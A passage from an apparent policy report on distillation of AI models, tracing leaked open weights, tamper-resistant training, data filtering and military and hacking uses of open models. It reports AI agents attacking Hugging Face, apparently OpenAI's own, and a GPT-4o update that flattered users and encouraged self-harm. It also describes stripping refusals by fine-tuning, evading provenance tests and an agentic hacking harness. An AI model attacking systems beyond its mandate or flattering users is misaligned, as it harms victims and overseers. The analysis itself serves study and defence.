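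The US government then took up the complaint. A White House memo in April repeated it, and on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the charges company by company:

- DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024.
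- Moonshot had drawn millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models from mid-2025.
- Alibaba had distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models.
- MiniMax had extracted step-by-step reasoning and data for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.
- StepFun had taken reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

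The agencies believed that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. They didn't claim that it had directed them.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed it as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. After an earlier round of accusations, the embassy said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", as quoted by TechRadar. Later in September, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

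The figures come from companies that compete with the firms they accuse, and from a government that treats China as a rival. They may still be accurate, and the charges are specific enough that the accused firms could have disputed them in detail. Qian, an analyst quoted by ASIS International, says beliefs about distillation are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

### How much capability does distillation transfer?

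The accusers describe the effect of distillation differently. The September advisory calls it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", CyberScoop reports. It also argues that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House official behind the memo, had claimed only that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the resemblance is partly superficial, the companies have gained less than the advisory suggests.

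If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported contained roughly 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. Meta trained LLaMA's largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2023, nearly 90 times as many. So the distilled text can't have replaced the main training of the Chinese models, and their developers still needed chips, engineers and a pretrained model of their own.

But the amount of text is a poor measure of how much a model learns from it. Alpaca's 52,000 examples were enough to make LLaMA follow instructions. The advisory describes companies seeking reasoning, coding and reinforcement learning data in particular, where good examples are expensive to produce and a small number may help a lot. Distillation therefore probably explains some of these firms' progress in such skills, but counts of exchanges can't show how much. Measuring that would require training the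 same model with and without the distilled data, which only the accused companies can do.

RAND's experts were similarly unsure in 2024. They disagreed about many kinds of attack, but most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks, including distillation, was very uncertain.

Limits on outgoing data do little to stop distillation. At four bytes per token, 16 billion tokens take up 64 GB, about 3 percent of the size of a 2 TB model, and they leave as the answers the developer sells. RAND instead recommends watching for unusual patterns of queries, both within one account and across many. The September advisory goes further and suggests that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Even accurate detection would not stop distillers from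 buying records of other people's conversations with the model, which Martindale considers harder to stop than direct campaigns.

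## Can a circulating copy be traced, recalled or disabled?

Closing an account stops further distillation, and fixing a security hole stops further theft, but neither affects weights already in circulation. A developer has to find those weights before it can do anything about them. The obvious place to start is Hugging Face, which hosts millions of models and publishes records about each one.

### What hosting platforms record

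A model's page on Hugging Face shows its upload date, download count, licence and, if the uploader filled in the field, the base model it came from. The download count gives a rough idea of how far a model has spread. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 16 unsolved problems, puts gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, at more than 3 million downloads a month. The number of users could be lower, because one company's servers may fetch the same file repeatedly, or higher, because someone who downloads it once can pass it to thousands of others.

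Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, used these records to reconstruct model families. They collected the entries for all 2,556,240 models on the site as of 3 February 2026. For each one they looked first for a tag naming a base model and then, if there was none, searched three other fields. This gave them a parent for 750,495 models, or 29 percent. After they removed faulty links, the family network contained 685,139 models, among them:

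- 243,502 fine-tuned models
- 270,177 adapters, which are small add-ons to a model whose own weights stay unchanged
- 124,908 quantized models
- 14,455 merged models

About 44 percent of the network belonged to a single connected group that included a few heavily reused models, such as GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B.

Some of the other 71 percent are original models with no parent to declare. Others have an undeclared parent, and the records don't show which models are which. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes the information needed to govern this supply chain as systematically missing.

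*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models and found that 67 percent had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. Even a complete entry can mislead about the licence. Among 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, the child had a different licence in 15 percent of cases, usually a more permissive one. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on its terms too, but derivatives that changed licence most often switched to MIT or Apache 2.0, which contain none of Gemma's restrictions on use.

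Most of these gaps probably come from haste or indifference. But someone who uploads a leaked model has a stronger reason to leave the base-model field empty or falsify it.

Copies are much harder to see outside the platforms. Anyone who joins a torrent can see the network addresses of the people sharing it at that moment, but not those of people who finished earlier and left. Outsiders can't see a copy on a private drive or a company server. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that people can run open models on their own hardware, where the developer has little insight into what they do. A model also needs no internet connection to run, so there may be no traffic to monitor.

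### Hashes and comparisons of weights

Suppose an investigator does find a suspicious model. There are four main ways to check where it came from.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Changes that weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The hash of the original and the suspect file | Any change at all |
| Comparison of weights | Both sets of weights | Rearranging or restructuring the network |
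| Output fingerprint | Permission or ability to query the suspect model | Further training, different settings or instructions |
| Watermark | A mark that the developer planted before release | Quantization, fine-tuning, merging, cutting out parts of the network |

A hash is a short number that a program computes from the entire contents of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and with modern methods two different files practically never do. A platform can therefore check every upload against a list of known hashes with very little computation and practically no false alarms. But changing one weight out of billions produces a completely different hash. Quantization changes nearly all the weights, and volunteers had quantized LLaMA within days of the leak.

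Comparing the weights themselves is much harder to defeat. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from different random numbers, as they would if their developers had trained them separately. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because shuffling them consistently doesn't change the model's answers. Which unit ends up doing which job depends on the random starting values. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't change their order.

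The simpler of their two tests uses this as follows:

1. Take the rows of weights from the same layer of both models.
2. Pair each row in the first model with a row in the second, so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
3. Check whether row 1 has ended up with row 1, row 2 with row 2, and so on.
4. Repeat for the other layers and combine the results.

The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation,

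$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

where $h$ is the number of units and $d_i$ is how far apart the two rows of pair $i$ are in their layers. If every row is paired with its own counterpart, all the distances are zero and $r = 1$. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle and $r$ is close to 0. From $r$ the researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong between unrelated models.

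The researchers tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as the smallest Llama. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for Llama 2. The researchers also confirmed Mistral's account that the leaked Miqu model came from Llama 2.

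Someone who copies a model can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that pairs up the units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that any shuffle must reorder in the same way. If the two pairings agree, the models are related. On the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. On related pairs they were almost zero, and they stayed near zero even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Unlike the first test, the second has no mathematical guarantee.

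Neither test detects distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random initial weights, so its final weights are independent of those of the model it learned from, and the tests correctly show this. They would not help settle the accusations against DeepSeek and the other Chinese companies.

The tests also don't show which of two related models came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) tries to work this out from the weights alone. On a documented family of five Stable Diffusion models, the method got all but one of the links right.

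A full comparison requires downloading both models, which is slow for a platform with millions of them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) instead reads the same small sample of positions from every model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this means downloading 100 to 300 MB rather than about 15 GB, and it takes about two minutes. Quantization barely affects the comparison. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model had a similarity score of 0.998 with the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The tool fails on some kinds of restructuring, and it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

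In their main test, the two developers checked 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent model. The tool identified the right parent each time and raised no false alarms on 107 pairs of unrelated models. The developers describe this as "no errors at this scale". No outside group appears to have repeated the test yet.

### Fingerprints from outputs, and watermarks

If a company offers a model only as an online service, investigators can't read its weights, but they can take an output fingerprint by recording how it responds to a fixed set of prompts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses answers a single token long and compares how often each model gives each answer. This method assigned 59.5 percent of 163 models to the right family, against 18.4 percent by chance, so its result is a useful hint but not proof.

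A model's outputs are a weaker guide to its ancestry than its weights because later training also shapes the outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's predictions differed more from those of CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on program code, than from those of Amber, which another group trained separately.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead fingerprints models by how they refuse harmful requests, and reports high accuracy on 76 derivative models. This approach may be weak because refusals are among the first things people remove. According to CBS News, a Hugging Face search for "abliterated", the usual label for models that no longer refuse, returns more than 8,000 results.

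Developers can also plant watermarks instead of relying on natural resemblance. Some watermarks appear only in the text a model generates. The software that picks each word adds them, so anyone who runs the model can switch them off. Others are part of the weights, either as an unusual response to a secret prompt or as a faint pattern in the numbers. A developer can also mark each recipient's copy differently to identify whose copy leaked. Mistral may have been able to do this with Miqu.

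Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for generated text can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing parts of the network). People routinely make these changes to open models, even when they aren't trying to hide anything. There is also no standard test of how well watermarks survive several such changes in a row, so there is no general error rate. Watermarking also doesn't help trace copies released or leaked before the developer added the watermark.

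### False alarms among two million models

Accuracy that sounds excellent for one suspect can be poor for a search. Suppose a developer wants to find descendants of a leaked model among two million public models, using a test that raises one false alarm per 10,000 unrelated models. The expected number of false alarms is

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 200.$$

If the site holds 20 real descendants and the test catches all of them, it flags about 220 models, of which only 9 percent are real descendants. Sending takedown notices for every flagged model would mean wrongly accusing about 200 people.

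Most published tests can't guarantee even that error rate. *Stemma* (2026), which compares several output fingerprints on 770 pairs of models, warns that false claims about a model's origin can do legal and reputational harm. It therefore reports how many related pairs each method detects when false alarms are limited to 1 percent of unrelated pairs. That limit is strict for the field, but it would still mean 20,000 false alarms among two million models.

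modelDNA raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs, but a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 2.8 percent would do the same about one time in twenty. The result is therefore consistent with anything from no false alarms to more than 50,000. The true number is probably far below 50,000, because related and unrelated models separated clearly in the test, but 107 pairs are too few to confirm that.

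The simpler test by Zhu and colleagues does better because its false-alarm rate can be derived mathematically, provided that the developer trained its own model in an ordinary way. It also doesn't require trusting whoever made the other model. An investigator could demand a p-value below one in a trillion and expect practically no false alarms across the whole platform. However, deliberate shuffling defeats the test.

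A developer could screen models with a quick test and examine the flagged ones more carefully. If sampling each model takes two minutes, sampling two million would take one computer more than seven years, or a thousand computers less than three days. Searching one platform for descendants of one leaked model therefore seems feasible for a large company. Mapping how all the models are related is much harder, and Casper and colleagues consider it out of reach with current methods, partly because thousands of new models may arrive every day.

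### What proof of descent is good for

These methods work best when someone already suspects a particular model. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had based its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. On one measure of how the weights vary from layer to layer, the two models had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group's analysis then disappeared from the internet and no neutral party could repeat it.

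A court could get better evidence by ordering both companies to give their weights to an expert, who could run several tests and explain how often each test is wrong. Strong evidence that one model was derived from the other would make it hard for a company to claim it had trained its model from scratch.

Proof that one model was copied from another would not show who made the copy, when, or whether they had permission. Alibaba had published the Qwen weights, so proof that Huawei copied them would have raised questions about honesty and credit but not about theft. Permission is a simpler question for a leaked closed model, but the defendant might have obtained the file from someone else without knowing its origin.

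The methods in the table cannot find a copy that nobody suspects, because each needs either the file or a chance to query the model. A careful criminal group or foreign military laboratory can prevent both by running the weights on an isolated computer, and can do so for years. Whether treaty inspectors could do better is a separate question.

### Recalling a model or switching it off

A developer that keeps its weights closed can withdraw a model from everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI cannot withdraw in this way.

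Some simple arithmetic shows why getting most holders to delete the file isn't enough. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy, and the developer has a 99 percent chance of getting each of them to delete it. The chance that no copy survives is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 1 in 23,000. On average ten copies survive, and any one of them is enough to start the distribution again. Real holders don't behave independently of one another, but that hardly helps, because the people most determined to keep a copy are also the least likely to answer a notice.

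Takedowns can still be worthwhile because they deter casual users and give companies a reason to avoid the file. But a platform has to recognise a renamed derivative before it can remove it, and Casper and colleagues observe that platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify models that break their rules.

Fixing flaws in circulating copies is hard for the same reason that recalling them is. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter in July 2026 that open models allow outsiders to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company keeps its weights closed, replied that he thought it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop, CBS News reports. Open weights surely let more people look for flaws, but a corrected version reaches only the users who choose to install it, and those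 who were exploiting the flaw can keep the old one.

Developers can't switch off a copy remotely, because a file of weights is only data and does nothing until another program reads it. A developer could put a licence check into its own program, but users can run the weights with a different one, as they did with llama.cpp.

Casper and colleagues discuss three ways for a developer to retain some control while letting others run part or all of a model:

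- **Splitting the model.** The developer keeps some of the layers on its own servers, so the user's part is useless alone. Attackers can often reconstruct the missing layers if they are only a small part of the model, and nobody knows well how much a developer would have to hold back.
- **Locking it to hardware.** The model runs only on approved secure chips. This requires special equipment that many users don't have.
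- **Encrypting it.** The user runs an encrypted model, and only the developer can encrypt the inputs. Existing systems can manage tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model has.

All three stop short of an open release, and the survey treats them as ways to test a model before publishing it fully. They also have to be in place before the weights leave the developer's servers, so an intruder who copies the complete, unencrypted weights from those servers gets around them.

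### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also assume that copies will spread and try to make the model itself less dangerous. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but further training easily removes these refusals, as the $200 experiment with Llama 2 showed. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards difficult to remove. One method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, so that an attacker has less to recover. Other methods train the model to withstand simulated attacks.

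Developers of such methods often report that a model withstood thousands of examples of hostile training, but other teams have usually broken the defences with much less. Casper and colleagues report that, in outside tests, the best defence lasted several hundred training steps, each a small update of the weights. Models that resist longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. Even several thousand steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars, so it is unclear whether any of these defences is a serious obstacle.

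### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. Their software flagged every training document that contained at least two terms related to biological threats. In the main stage of training, they dropped all flagged documents, 8.4 percent of the total. For the final stage, they also tried a less strict filter, which used a small language model to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. That check used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

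They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original question set, while random guessing would score 25 percent. So the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no decline.

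The filtered models also resisted attack far better than models with safeguards added after training. After the researchers trained them on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps, the filtered models still had much less of the filtered-out knowledge than the unfiltered model. This was more than ten times as much hostile training as the other safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those other safeguards, but had no effect on the filtering.

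This is the most encouraging result for anyone who worries about weights that can't be recalled, but it has limits. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two chips and used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. A state or a well-funded group could run a far larger attack. The models were also small and, by the team's own account, not competitive with the best of their size. The questions test factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

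The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two defences complement each other, but no defence or combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right documents could simply read them, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where much of the skill lies in knowing what to look for. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

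### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to reduce the model's refusals to nearly zero without loss of ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

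Overall, the retrained gpt-oss performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model. In OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach that level either, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

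Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with open models that anyone could already download, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. It was generally the best in biology, though by small margins. They had not given the other models the same hostile training, so its real lead was probably even smaller.

Comparing a new model with the best one already available makes sense for a single release, because an attacker who already has DeepSeek's model gains little from a slightly better one. It works less well as a rule for the whole industry. If every developer makes this comparison, many small improvements can add up to a dangerous model even though no single release looked important.

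The gpt-oss results are also specific to a model from August 2025. Moonshot now claims that its open Kimi K3 consistently outperforms some closed frontier models in certain categories, including a test of rebuilding software projects in which it beat Claude Fable 5. The gpt-oss tests can't show what an attacker could do with a model that strong.

OpenAI's results with data filtering were less encouraging than those in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest one upside, which is that an attacker might not gain much from restoring the missing biology data.

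The two studies' findings may be compatible. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything that mentioned the subject, including many harmless documents, whereas OpenAI left about half of several datasets in place. A larger model may also learn more from what remains. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but seems sensitive to how developers do it, and that it is unclear whether larger models need more filtering. Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to make the comparison.

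Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A chatbot for the general public is almost as useful without information about enhancing viruses. Hacking is different because much of the knowledge needed to break into software is also needed to secure it, a problem that Casper and colleagues list as open. A developer could hardly have filtered this knowledge out of Claude Mythos without removing much of what made the model valuable to defenders.

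Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation, and found no mention of tamper-resistant training or any means of tracing copies. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. One, gpt-oss, came with tests of what happens when an attacker retrains the model. Casper and colleagues note that developers may not document everything they do.

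## Have armed forces and hackers used weights obtained this way?

Developers can't see who runs their models once the weights are public, so evidence of military and criminal use comes from military research papers, invitations to bid on military contracts, and records that hackers leave and investigators sometimes recover. The papers and invitations show that somebody tried a system or wanted to buy one, but they don't show that any system is in service.

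### ChatBIT

The best-known military example is ChatBIT, a Chinese chatbot for open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material). In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe fine-tuning a model they call LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records they collected online. Two of the six researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the other four at two universities.

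The team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a LLaMA-based chatbot from March 2023, on questions about military knowledge. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on a measure called BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of another, ROUGE. Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so an answer can score well even if it gets a fact wrong. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue should also match the wording of the reference answers more closely than a general chatbot does. The scores therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information.

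Reuters brought the paper to wide attention on 1 November 2024. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that the researchers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. The researchers did not say whether it had entered service, and China's Defence Ministry did not reply to questions.

The ChatBIT researchers' abstract names the base model as LLaMA-13B, part of the first LLaMA release in February 2023. ChatBIT may therefore be a military use of leaked weights, but the abstract gives no source for the file, and one of the universities could have had an approved copy. Pomfret and Pang give the same release date but misname the model as Llama 2 13B, and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) also names Llama 2.

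ChatBIT's performance has also been confused with Vicuna's. Tom's Hardware credits ChatBIT with about 90 percent of GPT-4's performance in the headline of *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model*. According to Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, that figure was a claim about Vicuna. Beating Vicuna by a few points on military questions does not mean that ChatBIT comes close to GPT-4.

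Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which prohibited military and espionage uses. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But she was comparing fine-tuning with the main training, and Stanford's Alpaca team had changed how LLaMA behaved with only 52,000 examples. Her doubt is more convincing when applied to the model's knowledge of military affairs, because a dataset of that size can add only a limited amount.

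A few days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US agencies and contractors working on national security. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that this would help make American open models the world standard, and that otherwise Chinese models would become the standard. Fortune (2024) called the timing "slightly awkward". But the earlier ban on military use had mostly restrained Americans who respected the licence, while researchers at PLA institutes had ignored it.

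### Other Chinese research and purchases

Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, found several more Chinese projects that used Llama models. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose the overall settings for jamming enemy radar, while smaller programs trained with reinforcement learning made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in exercises. Police researchers studied whether Llama models could summarise reports and classify incidents, with the police of Yueqing, in Zhejiang province, as one test case.

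Cheung concludes that such models are improving China's defence capabilities, and one of his headings calls them "deployed", but the examples he describes are all studies, simulations or demonstrations. They show that Chinese defence institutes want to adapt open models and can do so, but the jamming result, for example, depends on how accurate the simulation is. The public record could also understate the military's progress, because an army has little reason to publish a paper about a system that works.

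Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study from the security company Recorded Future, judges that the PLA has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. Haver also judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely built intelligence tools with both proprietary and open models, some of them foreign. The stated aims are broadly to make intelligence work faster, cheaper and more accurate. These are analysts' estimates, and even a confirmed purchase would not show that the tool worked or that anyone relied on it.

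### Do rare weapons distract from surveillance and targeting?

Most of these projects concern intelligence, surveillance or combat support, and none concerns biological or nuclear weapons. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that policy has neglected intelligence, surveillance and combat uses. They believe governments focused on thresholds for the computing power used in training and limits on publishing weights because they were preoccupied with hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither measure stops an armed force from using commercial models to watch people and select targets.

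They cite as a warning the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which used personal data in choosing targets in Gaza and, they write, facilitated a significant civilian death toll. They acknowledge that these systems are not foundation models, the general-purpose kind that includes Llama and GPT-4, but their American examples do involve such models. Primer advertised software that generates targeting reports automatically, and Scale AI presented an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use. Like the Chinese papers, these examples are clearer evidence of interest than of systems in service.

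Khlaaf and colleagues are right that the uses in which militaries have a documented interest look quite different from the dangers developers test for. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss covered biology and hacking, and removing biology from the training data would not hinder a surveillance tool. Defenders of the focus on rare weapons can reply that a single engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any targeting system, so precautions are justified before there is any record of use. That is a good reason to guard against rare weapons, but it doesn't justify neglecting surveillance.

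Their case against limiting the release of weights is weaker. They call such limits unsubstantiated, partly because attackers can extract training data and parameters by querying a hosted model. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the works they cite for this, is about recovering only part of a model, which is very different from having all of it.

They propose keeping personal data out of the training of commercial models, and possibly building separate models for military use. However, ChatBIT's makers collected their own military data and added it by fine-tuning, and a surveillance agency could do the same with its files on the people it watches. Removing personal data from the original training set would protect people whose details appear only there, but not people the agency already has records on.

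### The hacking campaign in 14 countries

Evidence about hackers is stronger than evidence about armies, because investigators have found AI models used in real break-ins. For example, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, published by the US security company CrowdStrike on 29 October 2026, describes attacks by a group that the company links to China. The group began using a program called ARTEX on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over the next 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and US defence and semiconductor companies.

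ARTEX is a harness, software that gives a language model tools such as a command line and a shared record of discoveries, but it contains no AI model itself, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. A main agent passes work to planning agents and worker agents, and when one line of attack fails, they try another. The China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on a DeepSeek model and also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

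Counts of the victims differ. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that the hackers had compromised about 140 organisations (Kapko, 2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*). According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), that number includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. CrowdStrike's own report confirms that the hackers installed a backdoor called BloodAlchemy at nine organisations after breaking in.

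The model mainly contributed speed and scale. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a person typing commands by hand typically manages up to 40 an hour, whereas the rate with ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes the techniques as familiar, and some attacks depended on material that the operator supplied. To break into a Greek government body, the agents used authentication keys from a 2022 copy of its mail directory, and the organisation had probably never changed those keys.

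DeepSeek publishes weights and also sells access to its models on its own servers, and the press accounts don't establish which Vapor Panda used. This matters because DeepSeek could have monitored and cut off a customer, but not someone running downloaded weights. CrowdStrike's summary refers to DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM", but that wording is too loose to show which it was. One intrusion alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which a hosting company would almost certainly have noticed if it was monitoring usage.

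Microsoft found that Storm-0940, a China-aligned group like Vapor Panda, also used ARTEX in its attacks. In several cases the group gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems in under three hours. Google has seen extortion gangs use ARTEX too. In early December YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) reported that officials suspected ARTEX had been used in further attacks, some of them unconfirmed. The program's developer, known as Autumn-27, withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but other people already had copies, so ARTEX kept circulating, as published weights do.

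### Hugging Face's defensive use of GLM-5.2

Three months earlier, open weights had helped the victim of an attack. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and the company had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what they had done. It first sent the log to leading models hosted by other companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

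Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own computers. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, and the work took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis didn't send the attack data or the credentials outside the company. Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so it has an interest in promoting their usefulness, but it added that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

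At the time, Hugging Face didn't know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or open weights. In August, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concluded that OpenAI's own agents had likely carried out the attack, so it probably came from a developer that keeps its best models closed.

### Would they have had a comparable model anyway?

Whether these uses of published weights count for or against openness depends on whether the user would otherwise have lacked a comparable model. The alternatives include weights that another developer has published, a hosted model reached through an ordinary or false account, and a model the user's own country can train. An alternative isn't really comparable if it is expensive or so closely watched that the user risks exposure.

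ChatBIT is weak evidence against openness. By mid-2024, when the paper appeared, Alibaba had published Qwen models of similar size, and the PLA could surely have asked a Chinese company for help. A 2023 study from Georgetown University found 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI. William Hannas, an analyst at the same university, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar". Without Llama, the researchers would probably have built much the same chatbot on another model. ChatBIT doesn't help to show how quickly Chinese developers would have progressed if no Western company had published weights.

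The same question applies to benefits, and Hugging Face is a stronger case. The company had already tried the obvious alternative and found it blocked. Asking the providers for an exception would have taken time during an attack, and the company would still have had to send credentials outside. Open weights made a real difference here, though one incident can't show how often defenders are in this position.

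Vapor Panda is the hardest case to judge, because the documentation for ARTEX suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and other Chinese hackers have used those companies' products. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that one group, Slime22, used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, inside a Taiwanese technology company, and that a small firm selling hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The security company Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. Such hackers can therefore get closed models, at least sometimes.

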